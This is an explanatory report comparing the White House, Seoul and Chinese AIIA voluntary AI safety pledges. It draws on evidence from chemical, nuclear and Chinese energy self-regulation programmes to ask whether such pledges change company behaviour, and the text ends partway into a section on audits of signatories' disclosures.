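# Do voluntary AI pledges change what companies do? Evidence from China and the West

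## What the companies promised

A voluntary AI pledge is a public promise by a company about how it will build, test or release its AI systems, where no law obliges the company to make the promise. Since 2023 governments and state-linked bodies have arranged several such pledges, and many of the largest AI developers have signed at least one. Three of them set the pattern. The White House obtained eight commitments from a group of mostly American companies, starting in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the state, launched its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. (The White House arranged a further accord in September 2026.)

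The three overlap a good deal. Each includes red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully) and some disclosure of what a model can and cannot do. None of them carries a penalty, which raises the question of whether the companies did anything differently after they signed.

It is easy to mistake compliance with a pledge for an effect of the pledge. Suppose a company has red-teamed every one of its models for two years, then signs a pledge to red-team its models and carries on as before. The company complies, because it does what the pledge says, whatever its reason. But the pledge has had no effect, in the sense that the company did what it would have done without it. Someone who checks only whether the red-teaming took place will learn that the company complied, but not whether the pledge changed what it did.

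A pledge can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. For example, a company might promise to bring in outside testers but only hire an in-house team, which it would not otherwise have had. Other effects are ones outsiders cannot see. If the company in the first example would have cut its red team the following year to save money, but kept it because of the pledge, then the pledge worked.

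Outsiders can check whether a company complied, at least where it publishes information, but to estimate a pledge's effect they have to guess what the company would have done without signing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they "changed their actions relative to what they may have done" otherwise. None of the three pledges requires a company to describe what it was already doing.

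### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the US government's voluntary AI commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

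The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies commit to:

1. red-team their models, in-house and with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
2. "work toward" sharing information about dangers with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders;
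4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
7. "prioritize research" on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

OpenAI posted the same list on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so the list is OpenAI's public statement as well as the government's.

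A scope line above the list limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This limit applies to five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks and public reports. On the day of signing, these five therefore covered none of the models the companies had on the market.

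Which later models the pledges cover depends on the meaning of "current", which the signatories left open. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and within a few years nearly every new large model exceeds it. If the threshold moves with the industry, the pledges cover only a model that outperforms all its rivals, and a company in third place has not committed to red-teaming its model.

For the second round, the administration changed which models the commitments cover. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company" that signs. The change makes sense because several of the eight newcomers sold software, chips or data services and were not competing to build the most powerful model in the world, so the July wording would have bound them to very little. The new wording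 still leaves out smaller or cheaper models released alongside the flagship.

The September text is also less strict. Signatories will consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they will red-team and share information only in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence in the preamble recognises that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles in developing AI.

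Both versions have an expiry clause, under which the companies intend to stand by the pledge "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration also presented the pledge as temporary, calling it "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in July and a "bridge to government action" in September. President Biden's executive order on AI then built on the commitments. As Wang and colleagues point out, the government later rescinded that order, but nobody undid the commitments. It is hard to tell whether they have lapsed under the expiry clause, because the clause doesn't specify a jurisdiction and nobody has the job of deciding when its condition is met. It is therefore unclear whether a state or European law would count.

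The verbs are also vague. A company can "invest in" security or "prioritize" research to almost any degree and say it has kept its word. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text for deciding when a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. They also noticed that some promises fit some signatories badly. For example, extra security for model weights means little at a firm that mostly does not develop models.

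Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires the companies to publish anything. A company could in principle keep most of the others without disclosing anything, and outsiders could not tell whether it had. The White House set up no monitoring, meaning checks by someone other than the signatory that it keeps its promises. It also set no penalty for breaking them, such as a fine or removal from the list.

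The companies promised to test for dangerous abilities and to report what they found, within limits, but they did not specify any finding that would stop a release. This omission matters for the comparison with Seoul. A signatory could discover that its new model gives real help to someone building a weapon, report this as far as was responsible, put the model on sale, and still comply with the letter of all eight commitments.

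### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge, ten months later, was an attempt to fill that gap. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: all seven from the first round, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The group was much more international than the White House's, with two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, two from South Korea and one from China.

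That one Chinese company was Zhipu. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

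The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. One paragraph briefly restates all eight of the White House headings as "current best practices". The rest is new and centres on safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Each company promised to publish one "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

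The signatories agreed on what the framework should contain. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets risk thresholds, levels at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces it. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives concrete examples. For instance, a company might say that it will not tolerate a model that lets an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company also describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company commits in advance to continue work only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold.

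The last step drew the most attention. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio singled out this promise to halt when he welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He added that regulation would have to accompany it.

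On paper, this is by far the strongest promise in any of the three pledges, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they explain the change in public. Read literally, the pledge means that a company whose model is about to cross a threshold could move the threshold, publish its reasons, and remain in compliance. The only constraint in the text is the embarrassment of doing so, which may be a real one.

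The transparency promises also leave companies ways out. Companies promised to report publicly on implementation unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help check whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. No one is assigned to monitor compliance, and there are no penalties for breaking the promises.

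The Seoul pledge is also a real case of the red-teaming example above. The British government announced that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and some had. In the same announcement, Anna Makanju of OpenAI cited "the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year" as the kind of practice the pledge would spread. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said his company already had rigorous policies and did extensive red-teaming. The pledge's main promise largely described what OpenAI was already doing. The pledge could affect such a company only by changing how it revised its framework or by keeping it from abandoning the framework later.

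Signatories that had no framework in May 2024 offer a better test of the pledge's effect, since it gave them a new task and a deadline. But they might have written frameworks anyway, because competitors were publishing them and customers and regulators were asking questions. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected part of the benefit to come from speeding up the creation of shared standards and helping the public judge individual companies. If he was right, the pledge would also affect companies that never signed, and comparing signatories with everyone else would miss that effect.

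### The AIIA commitments

AIIA launched in 2017 with leading Chinese technology firms and universities as members, and by 2019 it had drafted a "joint pledge" on industry self-discipline, according to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019). AIIA has close ties to the state. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which serves as AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT says in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that it drafted the 2024 pledge and issued it through AIIA.

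The AIIA pledge comes from MIIT's side of the government, not from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI services offered to the public. CAC writes rules that companies must follow and runs enforcement campaigns against the misuse of AI. The pledge exists alongside those rules.

Seventeen companies signed on 24 December 2024. The English text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists them under legal names that can be hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Beijing Volcano Engine" is the cloud arm of ByteDance. The others are Alibaba, Baidu, Megvii, 01.AI, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are also on the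 Seoul list.

Signatories make six commitments. The first is to name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a team, manage risk throughout a model's life, and "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The second is to have red-teaming experts test models before every "release or update". The third is to protect data by detecting attempts to poison the training data, encrypting operational data, and keeping users' uploads private. The fourth is to secure infrastructure with regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and an incident response plan. The fifth is to be transparent about safety measures and about a model's abilities and limits. The sixth is to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots.

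The AIIA pledge's testing commitment is broader than those in the Western texts because it covers all of a signatory's models, not only those at the frontier. Signatories also promise to test their models again when they update them. The commitment is weaker in that the testers can all be employees, whereas the White House and Seoul signatories also promised external red-teaming.

The pledges also differ in the dangers testers should look for. The White House list includes weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The AIIA text prioritizes a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in "industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". That reads more like a specification for a reliable commercial product than a search for catastrophic abilities, though a bad error in a hospital is also a safety problem.

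The revision was published on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT led the work, but the text carried the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions formed that February to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment is to cooperate internationally by joining global dialogues on safety, sharing experience of risk assessment, and helping to narrow the "global intelligence divide" through training and education.

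AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the change as a slight expansion, which seems fair, though it may be closer to a substitution. The 2025 wording of the sixth commitment has more on misuse but omits the 2024 phrases about bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents.

It is also unclear who made the new promises. The revised text lists no companies. Its "we" refers to the members of CnAISDA, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the founding members as universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. CAICT said it would work with the existing signatories to put the revised version into practice. That suggests CAICT regards those companies as covered, but the statement came from the convener, not the companies. For now, the safest reading is that the companies themselves have signed only the 2024 text.

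### How the three differ

| | White House (2023) | Seoul (2024) | AIIA (2024, revised 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | US White House | British and South Korean governments | AIIA, with CAICT as drafter; CnAISDA for the revision |
| Signatories | 7, then 8 more, then Apple: 16 | 16, then 4 more: 20 | 17, rising to 22; no company list for the revision |
| Main promises | Internal and external red-teaming, weight security, watermarks, public reports | Safety framework, thresholds, no development or release if risks stay above them | Safety teams, testing before release, data and infrastructure security, disclosure |
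| Risk thresholds | None | Yes, set by each company | None, only "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Deadline | None | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None in the text |
| Reporting duty | Report for each significant new model in scope | Public framework, with updates when it changes | General disclosure of safety measures and model limits |
| Monitoring | None | None | No monitor in the text; CAICT asks signatories for details |
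| Sanction | None | None | None |

Singer emphasises how much the Chinese AIIA text has in common with the Seoul text. He finds similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical language, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. That is plausible, and it matters politically that most developers of powerful models have now signed one or the other. But most of the shared promises came into the Seoul text from the White House commitments. The AIIA text has neither the threshold nor the promise to stop, which were Seoul's additions.

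The Chinese pledge comes closest to setting a risk threshold where it promises to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese version of the revised text makes the same promise, but describes the baselines as fitting "actual needs" (符合实际需求). A baseline could become a threshold if a company attached a consequence to it, but the pledge attaches none. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also noted the greater emphasis at Seoul on defining critical risk thresholds. CAICT's own report summarises the Seoul pledge as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and leaves out the thresholds.

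Singer suggests that the pledge may omit red lines because the Chinese government wanted AI to lift the economy and, after its crackdown on technology firms earlier in the decade, did not want to look as if it was overregulating again. He has no direct evidence from the drafters, but his explanation fits the preamble, in which the signatories say that a high level of safety will "support high-quality development".

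The AIIA text gives more space to data, infrastructure and open source than the Western pledges do. Data and infrastructure each get a full commitment, with more operational detail than anything comparable in the Western pledges. Open source gets half a sentence, while the Washington and Seoul pledges don't mention it. Both Western texts include promises to guard "unreleased model weights", but these stop being useful once a company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Several of the strongest Chinese developers publish theirs, and so does Meta, which signed both Western pledges. Singer counts the line on open source as a difference in substance, though it is weaker because the signatories didn't say which measures are "appropriate".

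These differences affect how well anyone can study the pledges. A safety framework with a due date is easy to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published one by the Paris summit. The promise to stop is much harder to check, since outsiders may never learn that a company quietly dropped a dangerous model, and a company that never gets near its threshold never has to act on the promise. Most of the AIIA promises concern things inside the company, like an encrypted database or a team with a named head, which outsiders learn about only if the company tells them. Some of these promises also overlap with existing duties. CAICT's report describes a safety assessment and a filing with the authorities as part of ordinary legal compliance before a company launches a generative AI service in China. When a Chinese signatory tests its model before release, it may be keeping its pledge,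 obeying the law, or doing what it would have done anyway to avoid selling a bad product.

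## What theory and other industries' pledges lead us to expect

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and steel mills made voluntary pledges long before AI companies did, and the results of some of those pledges are much better documented. American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so economists could compare companies that had made a pledge with companies that hadn't. No similar data exist for AI. Together with some theory, the older cases give a reasonable idea of what to expect from AI pledges, though they can't settle whether those pledges work.

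### When it pays to keep a promise

Assume for the moment that a company cares only about money. It keeps a promise when:

> cost of keeping it < private benefit + chance of detection × (sanction + damage to reputation)

The private benefit is whatever the company gains from doing what it promised, such as finding a fault before its customers do. Goodwill from signing doesn't count, because the company gets it even if it later breaks the promise. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for breaking the promise, such as a fine or expulsion.

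Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI company has promised to let outside experts test every new model for a month before release. The testers charge $2 million and the delay costs $8 million in lost sales, so keeping the promise costs $10 million. The testers usually find a few faults that would be more expensive to fix after release, which saves the company $4 million. If the company skips the tests, it won't be fined, but there is a 20% chance that a journalist finds out and the scandal costs it $40 million in lost business. The expected loss from skipping them is $8 million (20% of $40 million). Running the tests is therefore worth $12 million to the company, which is more than the $10 million they cost, so it runs them.

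Then a rival that made the same promise drops its own tests and starts releasing its models a month earlier. Some customers who would have waited switch to the rival, so the delay now costs the first company $13 million instead of $8 million. Keeping the promise costs $15 million in total, which is more than $12 million, so the company drops its tests too, though its opinion of testing hasn't changed. It would resume testing only if the chance of detection rose above 27.5% or it faced a fine of more than $15 million. Even that may not be enough, because people are probably less shocked by the second company to skip its tests than by the first. If the damage to reputation falls to $20 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 55%.

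The AI pledges have no monitoring or sanctions, so by this rule a signatory's behaviour depends on the private benefit and on what outsiders happen to notice. Outsiders would rarely notice a skipped internal test. If the chance of detection in the example were 2%, the company would skip any test that cost more than $4.8 million.

The rule also leaves out harm to everyone else. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, not just the firm responsible. If one careless AI developer causes a disaster, the public may turn against the careful ones as well. Each company would therefore like the others to be careful, but is tempted not to make the effort itself. However, a company so large that it bears much of the damage may find it worthwhile to behave well whatever the others do.

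Many sociologists would object that companies don't calculate like this, or at least that a pledge can change their incentives without any formal penalty. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes three ways this could happen. Chief executives can embarrass a laggard at a private meeting, which gives companies another reason to keep the promise. Managers can absorb new norms and come to want what the pledge requires. Members can also teach each other cheaper ways to comply. If these forces are strong enough, a pledge might work without sanctions.

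### Who signs

A pledge may also attract companies with poor records, which may have the most to gain from joining because they benefit from the other members' good reputation. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers face the same problem, since the people keenest to buy insurance are often those who expect to be ill.

King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen". Without a pledge, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once all of them have adopted the same code, the good and bad ones look much more alike. After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice. Membership only works this way if the organisers admit companies with bad records and outsiders can't easily check what members do. Once joining has eased the pressure on a company, it may even reduce its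 efforts, which economists call moral hazard.

This makes it hard to learn much from simply comparing signatories with non-signatories. Signatories might look worse only because worse companies signed. They might also look better because the pledge attracted companies that were already careful, as the Seoul pledge did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The chemical industry's promise

The best-studied pledge is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. A well-run company therefore had reason to care how its competitors behaved.

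The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no limits on emissions. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but let each company choose the amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could satisfy it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. The Seoul pledge similarly lets each company set its own risk thresholds.

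Monitoring was weak. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked without formal penalties. They took 1987 to 1996 emissions reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. Of the firms, 130 were members of the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

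The study found adverse selection in the programme's membership. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier lines of business. Large and well-known firms also joined more often, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to protect. Later entrants resembled existing members, so there was no sign that the programme was increasingly attracting polluters.

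Members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but this result is less secure. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better.

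A comparison with the years before the programme supports the same conclusion. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to firms outside it and so affected them more than its members. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's usefulness.

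The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Many members had therefore complied with the pledge, but it's hard to find evidence that the pledge had any effect.

The obvious weakness of the study is that firms chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to get around this with instrumental variables, which are factors that push a firm towards joining without directly changing the pollution at the plant under study. Suppose that Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. The pressure may make the whole company more likely to join Responsible Care, but it shouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner once the company joins for reasons like this, the programme probably deserves the credit. (The method fails if Dow copies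 what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this and found no sign of trouble, though such checks can't rule it out.)

Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a plain comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. Correcting for self-selection shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the original gap came from the kind of firm that joined. The programme's effect could plausibly range from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. Some versions of the analysis showed a statistically significant increase of 7% to 9%.

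Using a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists finally estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, a worse result than they had found before. Their estimates vary too much in size to rely on any one figure, but none of the main ones shows a meaningful reduction in pollution.

Membership does appear to have reduced accidents, however. The same two economists studied accidents at 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

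The decision rule suggests why the same pledge would work for explosions and not for emissions. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, may kill its workers, and ends up on the news. The company benefits greatly from preventing one, so advice from other members is worth following. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and few outsiders notice if a company releases somewhat more than it had to. Some AI risks are like explosions in that they also hurt the company, such as a model deleting a paying customer's files. Others, such as a model helping a stranger commit a crime, are closer to emissions.

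### When outside auditors came in

King and Lenox thought a pledge might need "informed outsiders", independent people who could see what members were doing and impose sanctions. King later made a similar point in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The features of effective programmes he listed there included pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial evaluation, and a forum for changing the rules.

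Responsible Care adopted part of this advice. The association announced compulsory outside certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years.

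Certification doesn't seem to have helped. The published version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. It finds no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) makes a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also finds no significant effect.

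One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, with goals and a process for meeting them, but did not hold it to a level of emissions. A company could pass with good paperwork and unambitious goals. In terms of the decision rule, certification made it easier to catch a company that lacked a system, but left companies free to pollute as before.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. The international environmental standard ISO 14001 also certifies management systems, and Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which certified sites cut their emissions by more than uncertified ones. The auditors may also have had little left to change, because by 2002 US laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

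The value of an outside AI audit therefore depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own safety framework tells the public very little if the framework is lax.

### Inspectors and threats

Some companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied the conditions that make this more likely, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They examined which of the facilities that had committed to self-regulation later improved their compliance practices and results.

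Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and it helped if regulators were watching their competitors too. This fits the example of the rival that drops its tests. If an inspector is likely to visit the rival as well, a company has less reason to fear that it will lose customers by keeping its promise.

Organisations that committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, however, were less likely to follow through than those that committed without one. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some managers regulate themselves because they think they should, and heavy-handed enforcement can undermine that motivation. A more cynical reading is that a company under threat signs whatever will make the threat go away. Regulators may also save their threats for difficult companies, which would make the threats look more harmful than they are.

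Short and Toffel found that facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their commitments, which suggests that signing a pledge may not reform bad companies. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

This seems to conflict with a well-known idea in political science, the shadow of hierarchy, which holds that industries regulate themselves only when they face a credible threat of legislation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to make them. But once the agreements had averted legislation, only a weak threat remained while companies carried them out. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to different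 market incentives.

The findings are consistent if signing a pledge and keeping it are separate decisions. A threat of legislation gives a company a reason to sign, but if signing removes the threat, the threat no longer gives the company a reason to keep the pledge. Regular inspections give it a reason to do so every year. The White House commitments fit this pattern well, since they outlasted the executive order that built on them.

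Threats of legislation can also backfire before anyone signs a pledge. The European Union suddenly raised the prospect of legislation for intermodal transport (freight that moves between ships, trains and lorries) when the industry was already working on self-regulation. The threat was credible but proved counterproductive.

If a pledge is meant to prevent a law, it also matters what kind of pledge impresses the public. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes an experiment on support for strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers told people that companies might regulate themselves instead, with either half or all of them using either 30% or 70% recycled plastic. The number of companies taking part affected support for the law more than the percentage they promised. An industry that wants to avoid regulation should therefore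 prefer a weak pledge that everyone signs to a strong one that only a few will accept.

### Why peer pressure worked on nuclear operators

The best positive case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade every commercial reactor site, and the chief executives see each other's grades in private. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

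The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the companies' position. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, including those with spotless records. The companies were also financially tied to each other. Federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The companies also insure much of their property through a jointly owned insurer, which considers INPO's evaluations when setting premiums. A chief executive with a bad grade therefore faced peers whose companies might have to pay for his mistakes.

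The industry also had a regulator that could close plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Such steps were rarely needed, but everyone knew they were possible.

The industry was also unusually easy to organise because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent an extra month on safety didn't lose its customers to a less careful operator in the next state, so one company breaking its promise didn't make it much harder for others to keep theirs.

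Still, the evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. No group of American nuclear operators stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that concentrated industries often lack a comparison group, because nearly every firm joins a programme at about the same time. Researchers studying frontier AI have the same problem.

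AI developers work under some of the same conditions as INPO's members. Only a few are at the frontier, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the others. But they compete fiercely and don't have to pay for each other's accidents.

### China's energy-saving agreements

In China, two large steel mills in Shandong province, at Jinan and Laiwu, signed pilot agreements with the provincial government in 2003 to use energy more efficiently. The idea was that a company would accept a target in return for official support, instead of having one set by law.

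The national programme that followed in 2006, the Top-1000 Enterprises programme, was much bigger and much less voluntary. It covered about a thousand of China's largest industrial energy users, which together consumed roughly a third of the country's energy. The government wanted them to save the equivalent of 100 million tonnes of coal between 2006 and 2010. Each enterprise signed a contract with a target, and the state counted energy savings when it evaluated local officials and the heads of state-owned companies, so companies could hardly refuse to take part.

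The government later reported savings of more than 150 million tonnes, well over the target. If that figure is accurate, the programme did far better than Responsible Care. Unlike Responsible Care, it gave each company a numerical target, and the state checked the results.

Some of the reported savings would have happened without the programme, and nobody knows what share. Officials set the targets quickly, largely by dividing up a national goal, without first studying what each plant could save or would have saved anyway. Chinese heavy industry was growing fast in those years, and a new furnace usually needs less energy per tonne of steel than an old one. The government was also closing outdated plants under other policies. In addition, the companies supplied the figures, and the local officials who checked them had their own targets to meet. The programme is good evidence that Chinese companies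 will meet, or at least report meeting, a target that the state cares about, but it is much weaker evidence about pledges with no numbers in them.

### Four predictions for AI

Evidence about the AI pledges could bear out or contradict each of these predictions.

1. Signatories will keep cheap, visible promises more often than expensive, hidden ones. Most should publish a document that has a deadline, while far fewer will give outsiders enough time and access to test a model properly. If companies turn out to be just as diligent about the things nobody can see, the decision rule is missing something important, perhaps the norms that the sociologists emphasise.

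2. Promises will weaken when keeping them means losing ground to a rival. A company may break its promise outright, but where it wrote the promise itself it will more likely revise the text. The best time to look is just after a competitor has released a stronger model or dropped a safeguard. A company that accepts a costly delay at such a moment, when it could have avoided one, would be good evidence against this prediction.

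3. Signing will be a poor guide to how careful a company is. Companies that were careful beforehand will mostly carry on, those with poor records will follow through least, and some companies that never signed will do as much as those that did. A clear improvement soon after signing, among companies that had previously done little and with no similar change elsewhere, would suggest that the pledge had an effect.

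4. Follow-through will depend more on whether a regulator keeps watching than on how loudly a government threatened to legislate beforehand. Where the threat disappears after the signing ceremony, effort should fade. Where officials continue to inspect companies or demand figures from them, compliance should hold up better, though mainly on whatever the officials measure. This is the hardest prediction to test in China, because a signatory there may be responding to the regulator and not to the pledge at all.

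## Audits of what Western signatories disclosed

By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence for an average of about half of what they promised, according to the study by Wang and colleagues, the most detailed check on the pledge. The scores measure what companies chose to publish, and most of the eight commitments didn't require them to publish anything, so the average is not the share of promises they kept.

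### Turning eight promises into 480 scores

Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators, each a phrase from the White House text turned into a yes-or-no question. The promise to red-team became three indicators: whether the company tests its models in-house, whether it brings in independent experts, and whether the tests cover every danger on the White House's list. The promise of public reports became seven. Rating 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 scores, each a 1 or a 0.

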